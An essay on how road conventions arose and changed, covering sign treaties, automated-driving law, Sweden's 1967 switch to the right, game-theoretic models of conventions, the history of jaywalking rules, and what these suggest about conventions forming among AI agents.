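Two systems of road signs can coexist because mixing them does little harm. A German driver in Ohio has probably never seen a yellow diamond with a bent arrow on it, but he can guess that the road is about to bend. If he guesses wrong, he may take one corner too fast. A government that switched systems to remove this small risk would have to pay for new signs on every road and for teaching its drivers to read them. Canada and Australia base their signs largely on the American manual, while several countries in South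 America and Asia mix the two systems.

In 2025 the UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety adopted a complete rewrite of the signs treaty that dropped the circular stop sign. It came into force on 12 November 2026, except in Chile and the Netherlands, which had rejected it. The new text still allows diamond-shaped warning signs as an alternative to triangular ones.

### Automated driving and the duty to have a driver

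By the 2010s carmakers were building systems that could steer and brake, and the duty to have a driver in control had become a legal obstacle. Governments first agreed on an amendment that still required a person at the controls but allowed driver-assistance systems if they met international standards or if the driver could override them or switch them off. The UN circulated the amendment in September 2014 and announced its acceptance in October 2015.

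Article 34 bis went further by treating the requirement for a driver as met while a vehicle is using an automated driving system, provided that the system complies with technical regulations and with the national law on its operation. The amendment defines such a system as hardware and software that control the vehicle "on a sustained basis", including its steering and speed, its response to events on the road, and its planning and signalling of manoeuvres. The article applies only in the territory of the state whose rules the vehicle meets, so French approval of a driverless car doesn't oblige Italy to admit it.

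Belgium, France, Luxembourg, Portugal, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland proposed Article 34 bis, according to *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* (2021) in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad. The UN circulated the proposal on 14 January 2021. Under the procedure in the United Nations' *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021), an amendment passes unless at least a third of the parties reject it or ask for a conference within twelve months, and it takes effect six months after that. The UN announced on 21 January 2022 that the amendment had been accepted. It came into force on 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank.

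The amendment took eighteen months to take effect, compared with almost nine years for the original treaty. Much of the difference arose because governments that did nothing in 2021 were counted as accepting the amendment, whereas in the 1970s they stayed outside the treaty and delayed it for everyone else. The United Nations lists formal acceptances of the amendment from only four countries: Finland, Switzerland, Britain and the Netherlands.

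Article 34 bis settled whether a car could lawfully operate without a human driver, but it did not settle how safe the car had to be. Another UN body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, works on safety requirements. On 24 June 2026 it adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, with support from Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The United States and China supported these common vehicle requirements although neither is a party to the Vienna Convention.

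The Forum adopted two versions because governments approve cars in different ways. In the European Union, an authority must test and approve a model before anyone can sell it, while American manufacturers certify their own. One version is a regulation under a 1958 agreement, and the other is a technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States.

The first version of the new rules, draft Regulation No. 185, can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object, and more than a fifth of them would have to do so to block it. UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month, which cannot be right for this version.

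The second version does not by itself change American law. Each country decides what to adopt, and according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its regulations. Sidley still expects the text to influence American regulators and give manufacturers a benchmark to use across markets.

Under the new rules, an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. There are few fixed tests of this. According to the UN meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, on monitoring after release and on a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must investigate incidents on the road, report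 them to the authorities and use the results to revise its list of hazards. The vehicle must also record safety-related data.

American lawmakers did not add compulsory crash reports to their model code until 1926, after about 25 years of motoring deaths. The 2026 rules imposed a similar duty when most of the world's roads still had no driverless cars. They will work only if authorities can tell a sound safety case from one that is merely persuasive, which is harder than checking whether a car stops within a set distance.

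In May 2026, the experts were still discussing who counts as a road user. The organisation Sentient Futures asked them to include animals in the definition. Some experts wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group put the question off until July.

None of this makes traffic rules the same in every country. An automated car has to obey the rules of the place where it drives, as the visiting motorist did in 1909. The timetable in the United Nations' *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025) shows a meeting in Geneva on 9 December 2025 of a separate group assigned to draft an agreement on how automated vehicles should behave in traffic.

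### How continental Europe came to keep right

Treaties did not prescribe which side of the road to use, but almost all of continental Europe now keeps right. Peyton Young, whose work on conventions introduced the driving-side game, gives the usual history. Before the French Revolution, carriages in much of Europe, including France, kept left, and pedestrians often kept right to face oncoming carriages. The revolutionaries associated the left with the carriages of the privileged, so keeping right came to seem more democratic. Napoleon's armies then spread the habit to the countries they occupied.

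This explains much of the map, since Britain and Sweden, which Napoleon never occupied, stayed on the left. It doesn't explain Russia, where Empress Elizabeth had ordered traffic to keep right in 1752. There is also little evidence about everyday habits on eighteenth-century roads, and the political explanation may be neater than what people actually did.

Portugal switched to driving on the right in 1928. Austria switched in stages from west to east, starting with Vorarlberg, on the Swiss border, soon after the First World War, so for years drivers crossing the country had to change sides on the way. Vienna and the remaining areas switched in 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, and the Czech lands followed in 1939 under German occupation.

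Nobody had shown that driving on the right was safer. Each country that switched gave its neighbours another reason to follow, as the game predicts when traffic between countries grows. Yet that pressure alone had not made Vienna switch in almost twenty years. The occupiers made it switch within months because they could give orders to everyone on the road without asking for their agreement.

### Sweden's switch in 1967

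Sweden was the last country on the European mainland to drive on the left. It shares long land borders with Norway and Finland, which both drove on the right. Most Swedish cars also had the steering wheel on the left, which put the driver next to the kerb and made it hard to see past a lorry before overtaking.

In October 1955 the Swedish government held an advisory referendum. About 83 per cent voted to keep driving on the left and 15.5 per cent to switch to the right, on a turnout of 53 per cent. Voters had some reason to oppose the switch. Every driver would have to relearn a habit and help pay for the change, while the gains would go mostly to people who crossed the border and to future drivers, who had no vote.

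Sweden's parliament nevertheless decided in 1963 to switch to driving on the right. Part of the case was a study of accidents involving Swedish vehicles abroad and foreign vehicles in Sweden. Both kinds of accident were rising faster than the number of vehicles crossing the border, and the investigators assumed that the difference in traffic rules was the reason.

The figures only weakly support this assumption, though it was plausible. Visitors may have driven further on each trip, or on busier roads. A better test would have compared Swedish drivers in Denmark with Norwegian ones, who were also visitors but were used to keeping right.

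Planners could not let drivers change over gradually. If a share *p* of drivers keep right, the rest keep left, and drivers meet at random, the two drivers follow different rules in 2*p*(1 − *p*) of meetings. That share is 18 per cent when a tenth of drivers have changed, rises to 50 per cent when half have, and returns to 18 per cent when nine-tenths have. Early converts face the most risk, since when only a tenth have changed, nine out of ten oncoming drivers still keep left. The only safe way to switch is to stop the traffic and restart it with everyone on the other side.

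Preparing for the change took four years. Operators had to convert or replace buses because their doors were on the left, where passengers would now have stepped out into traffic. Workers moved or replaced road signs and altered signals nationwide. Stockholm rebuilt complicated junctions, made more streets one-way and gave up its streetcars. The change cost about 600 million kronor (roughly 120 million dollars at the time), and the state paid most of it. The number of cars had about tripled since the referendum, so waiting had made the change more expensive.

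Experiments suggested that practising right-hand driving before the change could do more harm than good, presumably because drivers would then have two competing habits while only the old one was safe. Researchers also found that drivers who moved to unfamiliar surroundings at the time of the change made fewer errors than those who stayed at home. But when they returned to their usual streets, they made more errors than the drivers who had never left, because their new habit had not transferred to the places where they had learned the old one. The planners therefore didn't advise people to go away and practise.

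Pedestrians had to learn to look left first before stepping off the kerb. The government ran a long publicity campaign to make sure everybody knew the date and, just as importantly, knew that everybody else did too.

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right early on Sunday 3 September 1967. The authorities kept most private cars off the roads that morning. The few vehicles still out stopped at 4:50, moved carefully across to the right, and waited until 5:00 to drive on.

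In the first two months there were far fewer fatal accidents than usual, but the total number of accidents was about average. Drivers may have slowed down enough that crashes that would once have been fatal were minor. The authorities had also lowered speed limits temporarily and introduced new rules on pedestrian crossings, parking and priority. Nobody can separate the effects of these measures from those of switching to the other side of the road or of drivers' ordinary nervousness.

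| Year | Road deaths in Sweden |
|---|---|
| 1966 | 1,313 |
| 1967 | 1,077 |
| 1968 | 1,262 |
| 1969 | 1,275 |

Deaths fell by 18 per cent in 1967, though only the last four months of that year came after the switch. If the switch had caused the whole fall, deaths in those months would have had to drop by about half, so some of the improvement probably started earlier or had other causes. By 1969, deaths were only 3 per cent below their 1966 level. The simplest explanation is that people drove unusually carefully while keeping right felt strange, and less carefully once it became a habit.

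Nothing in the figures suggests that driving on the right is safer in itself, but the planners had moved nearly eight million people to the same side of the road as neighbouring countries without the surge in deaths that many had feared.

### Changing the colour of the stop sign

American stop signs changed from yellow to red after a 1954 revision of the national manual, and traffic did not have to be halted for the change. Yellow had been partly a compromise, because the red finishes available in the 1920s faded and were hard to see at night. By the 1950s manufacturers could make a red that lasted.

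Highway departments could replace the old signs as they wore out. Yellow and red stop signs could coexist for years because drivers saw the same octagon and the same word on both, and neither colour had an opposite meaning under the other system. Gradually swapping the meanings of red and green traffic lights would have been as dangerous as gradually changing the side of the road people drove on. A visitor from Detroit might have faced a similar danger on Fifth Avenue in 1920, where the signal colours had different meanings.

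Sweden could switch to driving on the right because one government had authority over every road in the country and could set the minute when everyone would change sides. Iceland did the same in 1968. Britain also considered switching in the late 1960s but rejected the idea as too dangerous and expensive. It had less to gain than Sweden, since its only land border is with Ireland, which also drives on the left. No authority has had the same control over the world's roads, and about a third of the world's people still live in countries that drive on the left.

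## The case that experience corrected road rules and will correct AI agents

In 1923, the first year with an estimate of how far Americans drove, motor vehicles killed 18.65 people for every 100 million miles travelled. By 2023 this mileage death rate had fallen to 1.38, less than a thirteenth of the 1923 rate, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. It was 1.30 in 2024, and the Council's estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.12. Anyone who expects AI agents to acquire good conventions through use can start from this record, in which driving became much safer over a century of strangers meeting on the road.

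The total number of deaths went the other way.

| | 1913 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4,200 | 44,762 |
| Vehicles | 1.3 million | 284.6 million |
| Drivers | 2 million | 238 million |
| Deaths per 10,000 vehicles | 33.38 | 1.57 |

Deaths rose almost elevenfold, while the number of vehicles rose more than two-hundredfold. Americans drove 3,247 billion miles in 2023. At the 1923 death rate per mile, about 606,000 people would have died that year. People would hardly have driven so much on such dangerous roads, so this figure can't be used to count the lives saved.

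The road death rate peaked at 30.8 per 100,000 people in 1937 and was 13.4 in 2023. A person's risk can rise even as each mile gets safer, if people drive more miles.

Part of the apparent fall in the rate, from 1.30 in 2024 to 1.12 in the first half of 2026, comes from comparing a full year with half a year. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* put the rate for the first half of 2026 at 10.4 per cent below the first half of 2024, which implies an earlier rate of 1.25. The Council also revises its estimates, and its first estimate for early 2024 was 3.1 per cent too high.

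For 2024 the National Safety Council counted 42,789 deaths, including those up to a year after the crash and those from crashes off public roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, counted 39,254 because it includes only deaths within 30 days of a crash on a public road. Over the same mileage, the federal count gives a rate of about 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Comparing the Council's 2023 rate with the federal 2024 rate would therefore show a fall of 14 per cent, while the Council's own figures show a fall of 5.8 per cent.

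The rate has not fallen steadily, either. It rose by 15 per cent between 2019 and 2023, and in 2024 it was still 7 per cent higher than in 2015. Better cars, roads and medical care also contributed to the long decline, so the rate alone cannot show how much drivers and lawmakers learned about rules.

### How a convention forms without a planner

On Saturday mornings, shoppers at the farmers' market in Madison, Wisconsin, walk counterclockwise around the Capitol square. *Evolution of Social Conventions* (2011), a set of university lecture notes, gives this as an example of a rule that people adopted over the years because the stalls leave little room for two-way traffic. Anyone who walks clockwise has to push through the crowd.

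Drivers make such rules too. Researchers tracked 209 encounters between drivers coming from opposite directions at one narrow stretch of road. Priority depended mainly on the direction of travel, an informal rule that had developed at that spot, so the driver who arrived first did not necessarily go first.

The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1739 that a convention gains force slowly, through "our repeated experience of the inconveniences of transgressing it". Young (2015) quotes this passage in *The Evolution of Social Norms* and agrees that norms usually evolve by trial and error, without direction from above.

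Young (1993) had already put the idea into mathematical form in *The Evolution of Conventions*. The drivers in his model have none of the common knowledge that Lewis required. Two of them meet in each period. Each recalls a random sample of recent meetings and picks the side that would have done best against the drivers in that sample. As in the driving-side game, that is the right if more than half of them kept right, and the left if fewer than half did. Occasionally a driver chooses at random instead, through inattention or curiosity.

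The lecture notes work through a small version in which drivers remember only the four choices made in the last two meetings. Both drivers keep to whichever side was chosen at least three times, and if the choices are split evenly, each tosses a coin. Without errors, the society eventually settles on one side and stays there. Recent events matter most. If both drivers kept left in the first meeting and both kept right in the second, the society ends up on the right 80 per cent of the time, because the two lefts are about to drop out of memory.

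Now suppose drivers choose at random one time in ten, so they pick the wrong side one time in twenty. In a left-driving society, a single error is normally forgotten after two meetings. Two errors close together leave two lefts and two rights in memory, and the society can then return to the left or switch to the right. With these numbers, it takes about 170 meetings on average for everyone to switch from left to right. If drivers choose at random only once in ten thousand times, a society that starts on the left has a more than 99 per cent chance of still driving on the left after a million meetings.

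The model therefore produces long periods of stability and sudden changes. It also explains why two similar countries can end up driving on different sides, since early chance events determine which convention each one gets. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, accepts that philosophers and preachers can persuade a society to adopt a new convention, but he thinks ordinary individual variation is probably the more important source of change. If enough people happen to deviate in the same direction, they can cause everyone else to switch without planning to.

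Sweden's switch in 1967 does not fit this account, because a parliament ordered it. Shalizi, in *A Myopic (and Sometimes Blind) Eye on the Main Chance*, a 1999 review of Young's book on the subject, noted that the models had no agents who could change the rules of the game and called adding them an obvious direction for further work.

A convention doesn't always form, either. *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2003) simulated 40 drivers on a two-lane ring, half going in each direction. Each driver looked ten zones ahead and chose a lane by weighing what the other cars were doing, the danger immediately ahead and its own habits. When two drivers collided, new ones with different dispositions replaced them. In thousands of runs, habit did more than any other factor to help drivers settle on one side, and random errors made it harder.

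In one of the failed runs, 18 of the 40 cars kept to the opposite side from the rest, but the drivers were so good at dodging that nobody crashed after the first few moves. No driver was ever replaced, so the two habits continued side by side indefinitely. Software agents that are good at working around one another's quirks might also keep incompatible habits, because no failure would be serious enough to make anyone fix the mismatch. In Young's model, errors are the only way out of an established convention, so very reliable agents could keep a poor one for longer than careless humans would, unless their developers deliberately tried alternatives.

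### The yield sign

The American yield sign began as a local trial. In 1950 Clinton Riggs, a police captain in Tulsa, Oklahoma, put up a sign he had designed at First Street and Columbia Avenue, a junction with many crashes. It was yellow, shaped like a keystone, and read "Yield Right of Way". Luna (2026), in *Evolution and Standardization of the Yield Sign in U.S. Traffic Control*, reports that crashes there fell significantly within a year and that nearby towns copied the sign. The yield sign entered the national manual in 1954 as an inverted triangle.

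The feedback loop worked here much as its defenders describe. The police noticed a pattern at one corner and decided that drivers were unsure who should wait. They tried a sign that didn't require a full stop, and other towns could see the result before they paid for signs. The law already contained rules on right of way, so the sign showed which drivers had to give way at that corner, and they didn't have to learn a new principle. One town could also use yield signs even if the next town didn't.

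The evidence from Tulsa is thin, however. The police had picked the junction because of its bad record, and some junctions have bad records partly through bad luck. Crashes at such a place often fall the next year even if nobody does anything. A fair test would have put signs at half of the city's worst junctions and compared crashes there with crashes at the other half.

The manual did not shorten the sign's wording to "Yield" until 1961, and the sign did not turn red and white until 1971, well over a decade after stop signs had changed to red.

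### Simulated drivers and groups of chatbots

In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) tested whether simulated cars could learn road rules that nobody had programmed into them. They trained the cars by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a score. A car gained a point for reaching its destination and lost one for hitting another car or leaving the road. Both cars in a collision lost the point, whoever was at fault. Smaller penalties discouraged jerky and slow driving.

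The cars learned to keep to lanes, stop at signals and slow down for pedestrians. At a junction copied from a real one, the car that arrived first left first about 85 per cent of the time. The cars kept a safe distance from the vehicle in front in 98.45 per cent of cases, compared with 99.56 per cent for human drivers in real recordings.

These rules appeared only when the cars needed them. A car alone at a junction gained nothing by stopping for a signal, and cars that could see well sometimes crossed safely on red. The cars obeyed more often when the researchers added traffic and made the simulated sensors less reliable. But when their vision became too poor, the cars couldn't learn lanes properly.

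The cars received the signals as numbers with no preset meaning. After training, the researchers had to watch the cars drive to find out which number had come to mean "stop". Another training run could have given the same number the opposite meaning, just as signal colours once had opposite meanings on Fifth Avenue and in Detroit.

But a single neural network drove every car. When two cars met, each was in effect dealing with a copy of itself, trained on the same experience and towards the same total score. The experiment shows that a convention can emerge from repeated failure in one company's fleet, but not what happens when two companies' separately trained cars first meet on the road.

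Later work studied language models instead of cars. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports experiments with groups of 24 agents. Agents were paired at random, and each picked one of ten letters as a "name". Both gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. The agents could see their last five encounters, but nobody told them they belonged to a group. With three of the four models, all since superseded, the whole group had agreed on one name by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

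The agents learned much as Young's drivers do. In one test with two names, agents repeated a successful first choice 99.4 per cent of the time and switched after a failed one 97.3 per cent of the time. Yet the groups chose some names more often than others that were equally good. Even when individual agents started with no preference, their reactions to past successes and failures favoured one name by the third encounter, and the group usually settled on it. A developer who tested the agents one at a time would have missed this bias.

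Ashery and colleagues also found that a large enough minority of agents that always used a different name could overturn an established one. This is consistent with the tipping point of one half, which applies to what each agent remembers. Suppose a quarter of a large population always uses a new name, and everyone else copies the majority of their last five partners. About one in ten of the others will have met the new name at least three times and will switch. The new name's share is then about 33 per cent, so more agents meet it often enough to switch, and the change accelerates. A group of developers could use this method to correct a bad convention without first persuading half the market, but a group with worse intentions could also use it to spread a bad one.

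Each of these groups consisted of copies of one model, so the later work has the same main limitation as the driving simulation.

### What developers can do that traffic officials could not

Road officials lost information at almost every step of the feedback loop. In the 1920s, a policeman arrived after a crash and ticked boxes on a small card. By contrast, a developer can log every message an AI agent receives and every action it takes, including the ones before anything went wrong.

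The developer of an AI agent can test a new rule before any customer depends on it, whereas William Potts had to try his amber light on live traffic. If the buyer's and seller's agents lose their connection halfway through an order and the buyer complains of two deliveries, the seller's developer can see in the log that the seller's agent sent the order again and that a second copy arrived from the buyer's agent. The developer can then rerun the exchange thousands of times in a test, cutting the connection at the same message, to try a rule under which only the agent that started the exchange resends.

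AI agents can also adopt a new rule much faster than drivers can. Sweden needed four years to prepare its drivers, while a developer can update every copy of an agent overnight. If that developer's agents make up 60 per cent of the population, the update alone carries the new rule past the tipping point, and the other agents do better by following it. A developer with 30 per cent cannot do this. If only its agents switch, agents that meet at random will follow different rules in 42 per cent of meetings.

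Communication may solve that problem. Drivers cannot stop to negotiate at every encounter, but two software agents may be able to negotiate in a fraction of a second. An agent with the updated rule could tell an older agent which rule it follows, and the two could agree on which rule to use for that exchange, whatever other agents do.

This is a good argument that one competent developer can learn faster from a failure than a state highway department could. The argument is weaker when the failure involves agents from two developers. Each developer has a log of its own agent's behaviour but may know little about why the other agent acted as it did, and it cannot replay the encounter faithfully without a copy of that agent. An update can also fail to fix the fault it was meant to remove, as robotaxi operators have found.

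### The argument for learning by deployment

In *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (R Street Institute, 2026), Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer describe an "invisible graveyard" of people killed by excessive caution. In 2017, Congress failed to pass two bills that would have created a federal framework for driverless cars. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer do not blame all these deaths on the bills' opponents, but they maintain that earlier and wider use of driverless cars would have saved many lives.

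Their lesson for AI is that "real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance". They object to the more than 1,500 AI proposals then pending across the United States and want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop leading models. They would still let states run limited trials of new uses. Hoover's conference made much the same complaint about motor laws that changed at every state line, but it left the states free to make those laws and learned from the differences.

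The general point is sound, because a regulator who blocks a safer technology keeps a more dangerous one on the road, and people die as a result even if nobody can name them. But the 278,000 deaths measure the size of the problem, not what the bills would have achieved. If driverless cars had covered 1 per cent of all miles in those years, with 80 per cent fewer deaths per mile, they would have prevented about 2,200 deaths. That would have been well worth achieving, but the estimate depends on both assumptions, and a fleet that expanded before it was safe could have caused more deaths instead. Frazier and Thierer also compare policy towards driverless cars with policy towards AI, and do not discuss how drivers came to share rules in the first place.

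Others support learning through use without appealing to traffic conventions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly, and they favour policies that make society more resilient to failures. If they are right about the pace, there should be time to find many faults while the effects are still limited. OpenAI has defended what it calls iterative deployment, in which a company releases successively more capable systems so that it and the public can learn from each one before the next arrives. Both positions are mainly about how people adjust to AI, so they only indirectly support the case for conventions between agents.

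### Whether experience finds good rules at a reasonable price

A falling death rate does not show that drivers learned with little loss of life, or that they ended up with the best rules available. If the US death rate per mile had stayed at its 2019 level, about 5,800 fewer people would have died in 2023. Americans already had the cars, roads and laws of 2019, so the extra deaths were not needed to discover something new.

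The rules may also be worse than the alternatives. Young, whose model provides much of the theoretical support for this view, wrote in 2007 that societies do not choose their norms. Norms arise from accident and precedent, and an inefficient one can be very hard to replace once people expect it.

His theory does give some reason for optimism about games in which an action has value only if the other party matches it. In these games, if one convention is better for everybody than another, rare errors will lead the population to it in the long run. That may take an extremely long time, as the million meetings in the lecture notes suggest, but software agents might have a million meetings in a day.

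Speed does not help when an action also brings a private benefit. Suppose agents can confirm orders in two formats. If both sides use format A, each gains 5, and using A is worth another 1 to an agent whatever the other side uses. If both sides use format B, each gains only 2, but B also simplifies an agent's own bookkeeping, which is worth 3 whatever the other side uses. A is the better convention, because everyone gets 6 if all agents use A and 5 if all use B.

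If a share *p* of agents use format A, then A earns 5*p* + 1 on average and B earns 5 − 2*p*, so A is better only when *p* is above four-sevenths, or about 57 per cent. A population that uses A will therefore switch once about 43 per cent of agents use B, while a population that uses B will switch only once about 57 per cent use A. This means random errors move the population from A to B more easily than from B to A. In Young's model, if errors are rare, almost everyone will use B almost all the time in the long run, and more frequent meetings between agents only make this happen sooner.

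## The case that road rules were made by lobbies, experts and the state

Some historians think that campaigning by organised groups determined road rules more than drivers' experience did. In the 1920s, American car dealers and motoring clubs bought advertisements, hired experts and lobbied city councils. On this view, crashes put governments under pressure to act, and these groups decided what lesson to draw from the crashes. Young's model leaves out this influence, because its drivers can only choose a side of the road.

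The historian Peter Norton provides much of the evidence. His *Street Rivals* (2007) reports that traffic killed well over 210,000 Americans from 1920 to 1929, three or four times the toll of the previous decade. In cities, about three in four of the dead were pedestrians. A rule to prevent these deaths could restrict either drivers or pedestrians.

### Streets open to everyone

Before 1920, Americans crossed streets wherever they wished, walked along them and let their children play in them. The law mostly supported them. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* notes that as late as 1926, a traffic survey found that no Chicago law stopped pedestrians from using any part of a roadway at any time. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a Joliet rule that made pedestrians use crosswalks or cross at right angles. A New York judge said in 1923 that nobody had an inherent right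 to drive, because driving was a privilege that the state could limit or withdraw.

A safety expert remarked in 1923 that juries, too, almost always gave the pedestrian the benefit of the doubt and made the car owner pay, whoever had caused the accident. When police in Kansas City tried to keep people out of the roadway, some women hit officers with their parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement. For a while, New York's police arrested boys for playing in the street, but they stopped because the arrests frightened the children and angered their parents.

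Most people who wanted safer streets therefore wanted slower cars. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was 10 miles an hour. Indiana's was 8, and by 1919 the state had raised it only to 10. The police could hardly enforce such limits, so some campaigners asked for governors, devices that stop a car from going above a set speed. In a 1926 survey by the magazine *American City*, 318 police chiefs wanted cities to require governors and 161 did not. But the top speed they suggested averaged about 35 miles an hour.

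### The Cincinnati vote

In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Speed was much of a car's appeal to buyers, and the city's motor businesses ran a large, well-funded campaign against the proposal. In November, voters rejected it by seven to one.

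Carmakers, dealers and motoring clubs, who called themselves "motordom", were frightened all the same. Norton argues that they learned from Cincinnati, more than from any other episode, that they had to change what people thought a street was for. The editor Edward Mehren had already called for this in an engineering magazine in 1922.

The vote is also evidence against the simple story that lobbyists overruled the public. Money may explain part of the seven-to-one defeat, but probably not all of it. A governor would have limited a car to 25 miles an hour on an empty country road as well as outside a school, so a voter could want safer streets and still oppose the proposal.

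### How crossing the street became jaywalking

A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was somebody who did not know how to walk in a city. In a 1911 Kansas City newspaper cartoon, jaywalkers mainly get in the way of other pedestrians. By 1913 the word more often meant people who wandered across the street without regard for traffic. In 1915 New York's police commissioner tried to apply it to anyone who crossed mid-block, and the *New York Times* called the word "a truly shocking name".

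Local safety campaigns, which motordom supported and influenced, told pedestrians to walk more carefully. In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa suit denounced careless pedestrians through a megaphone. In San Francisco in 1920, campaigners pulled people into mock outdoor courtrooms and lectured them in front of a crowd. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1921, Boy Scouts handed out cards explaining that cutting corners had been acceptable among horses but was now dangerous. One Michigan couple collected about fifteen warning cards by crossing outside the crosswalks.

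Pedestrians and some newspapers answered with "jay driver", which never caught on. Norton says this was because nobody as powerful as motordom promoted the term and because it did not fit very well, since people might call a driver cruel or selfish but would hardly take him for a bumpkin. In 1922 the American Automobile Association offered 25 dollars for the best insulting name for a bad motorist, but it did little to promote the winning entry, "flivverboob".

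The industry also tried to influence how newspapers reported crashes. In 1924 the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford, started an accident news service. Reporters filled in the Chamber's blank forms, and the Chamber decided who was to blame and sent its statistics back to the newspapers. Before the first forms came back, George Graham, the manufacturer who had proposed the scheme, was sure they would show the pedestrian at fault in most accidents. The National Safety Council, by contrast, had deliberately left fault off its own accident card.

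Within months, the New York traffic magistrate Bruce Cobb noticed that it had become fashionable to blame 70 to 90 per cent of all accidents on jaywalkers. He suspected that the motor industry was behind this. Five large newspapers used the word "jaywalker" about as often in 1924 as in all the years up to 1922 combined.

Motordom had taken over the diagnosis step of the feedback loop. Reporters recorded real deaths, but motordom, an interested party, decided what had caused them. It is harder to tell how many people changed their minds as a result. Norton concedes that the *Los Angeles Times*, which favoured cars, may have fairly reflected what its readers already thought.

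### From Los Angeles to a national model

Police in Los Angeles ordered pedestrians to stay out of the roadway, with no apparent effect. The Automobile Club of Southern California painted crossings and put up signs against jaywalking, and most people ignored those too. In 1922 the club joined other groups in a Los Angeles Traffic Commission. Motor interests dominated the commission, and a senior Studebaker salesman led it. Two years later it hired Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old doctoral student at Harvard, to solve the city's traffic problem.

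McClintock proposed an ordinance requiring downtown pedestrians to keep to the crosswalks and obey the signals. Where there was no signal, a pedestrian could raise a hand to stop oncoming cars. The city council approved the ordinance in November 1924, and it took effect in January 1925.

The *Los Angeles Times* reported that nobody used the raised hand because no pedestrian believed the cars would stop. The signal therefore did not make up for the lost freedom to cross anywhere, though it had looked like a fair exchange. In Sugden's crossroads game, the two drivers lose equally if neither slows down. But a pedestrian who tests a right of way against a car may be killed, while the driver risks a dent and a court case. A rule that gives pedestrians priority therefore needs more enforcement than one that gives drivers priority.

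The automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while the club taught people the new rules. Every radio station in the city broadcast nightly talks on them for a week. The police then blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, and most went back to the kerb, embarrassed, in front of an amused crowd. E. B. Lefferts, who ran the campaign for the club, thought ridicule worked better than any other method. Everyone who heard the whistle learned the rule and saw that others had learned it too, which is close to the common knowledge that Lewis required of a convention. Using whistles instead of fines also kept cases away from judges, who might have ruled for the pedestrian.

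By the winter of 1925–26, a visiting reporter found that pedestrians obeyed the signals just as drivers did. Herbert Hoover's National Conference on Street and Highway Safety then made the ordinance the basis of its Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance of 1927–28, as Norton explains in *Walk*, an interview by Hill (2025). The conference left out the raised hand. By late 1930, 23 cities outside California had adopted all or part of the model, and New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin had made versions of it state law. Some cities enforced the jaywalking rules for only a week or two at a time.

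Los Angeles had found a way to make pedestrians comply. But to learn whether this saved more lives than slowing the cars would have, cities would have had to try both and compare the number of deaths.

Norton denies that the change was a natural evolution or the choice of a democratic majority. He is more convincing on the first point than the second. An elected council passed the Los Angeles ordinance, the city's voters agreed to pay for pedestrian tunnels near schools, and Lefferts admitted that pedestrian control was not very hard to sell to a "motor-minded" population. Fast cars would also have frightened many people off busy roads even without a publicity campaign. But the danger did not determine who legally had to give way. Dutch drivers had priority on most urban streets in 1970, and by 1990 the Netherlands had removed or reversed that priority on a very large share of them.

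### Car design before 1966

By 1930 motordom had persuaded most Americans that pedestrians shared the blame for crashes. Carmakers largely escaped blame for another generation. Safety work concentrated on roads and drivers, as Weingroff (2021) recounts in *A Moment in Time*, a Federal Highway Administration history. The industry supported that work while building bigger, faster and more powerful cars. In 1956 Ford advertised a car with many safety features. It sold badly, and carmakers concluded that buyers did not want safety. The federal government was unwilling to tell private companies what to build.

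Researchers at the federal Bureau of Public Roads found that most crashes involved ordinary, responsible drivers working near the limit of their ability in complicated traffic. Safety campaigners, who often blamed "the nut behind the wheel", were partly right, since drivers do make mistakes, but telling ordinary drivers to be careful could have only a limited effect.

In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader focused instead on car design. He separated the first collision, when a car hits something, from the second, when the people inside hit the car's interior. A carmaker can make the second collision less deadly whoever caused the first. Nader also attacked General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair, which he said tended to go out of control and roll over. He accused the established safety organisations of blaming drivers because the motor and insurance industries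 paid for their work.

Senator Abraham Ribicoff began hearings on traffic safety in March 1965, and Nader testified in February 1966. The day after his testimony, two men asked a Capitol guard where he had gone. They were part of an investigation that General Motors had commissioned to find material against him. The company's president, James Roche, apologised at a televised hearing in March 1966, and Nader's book became a bestseller.

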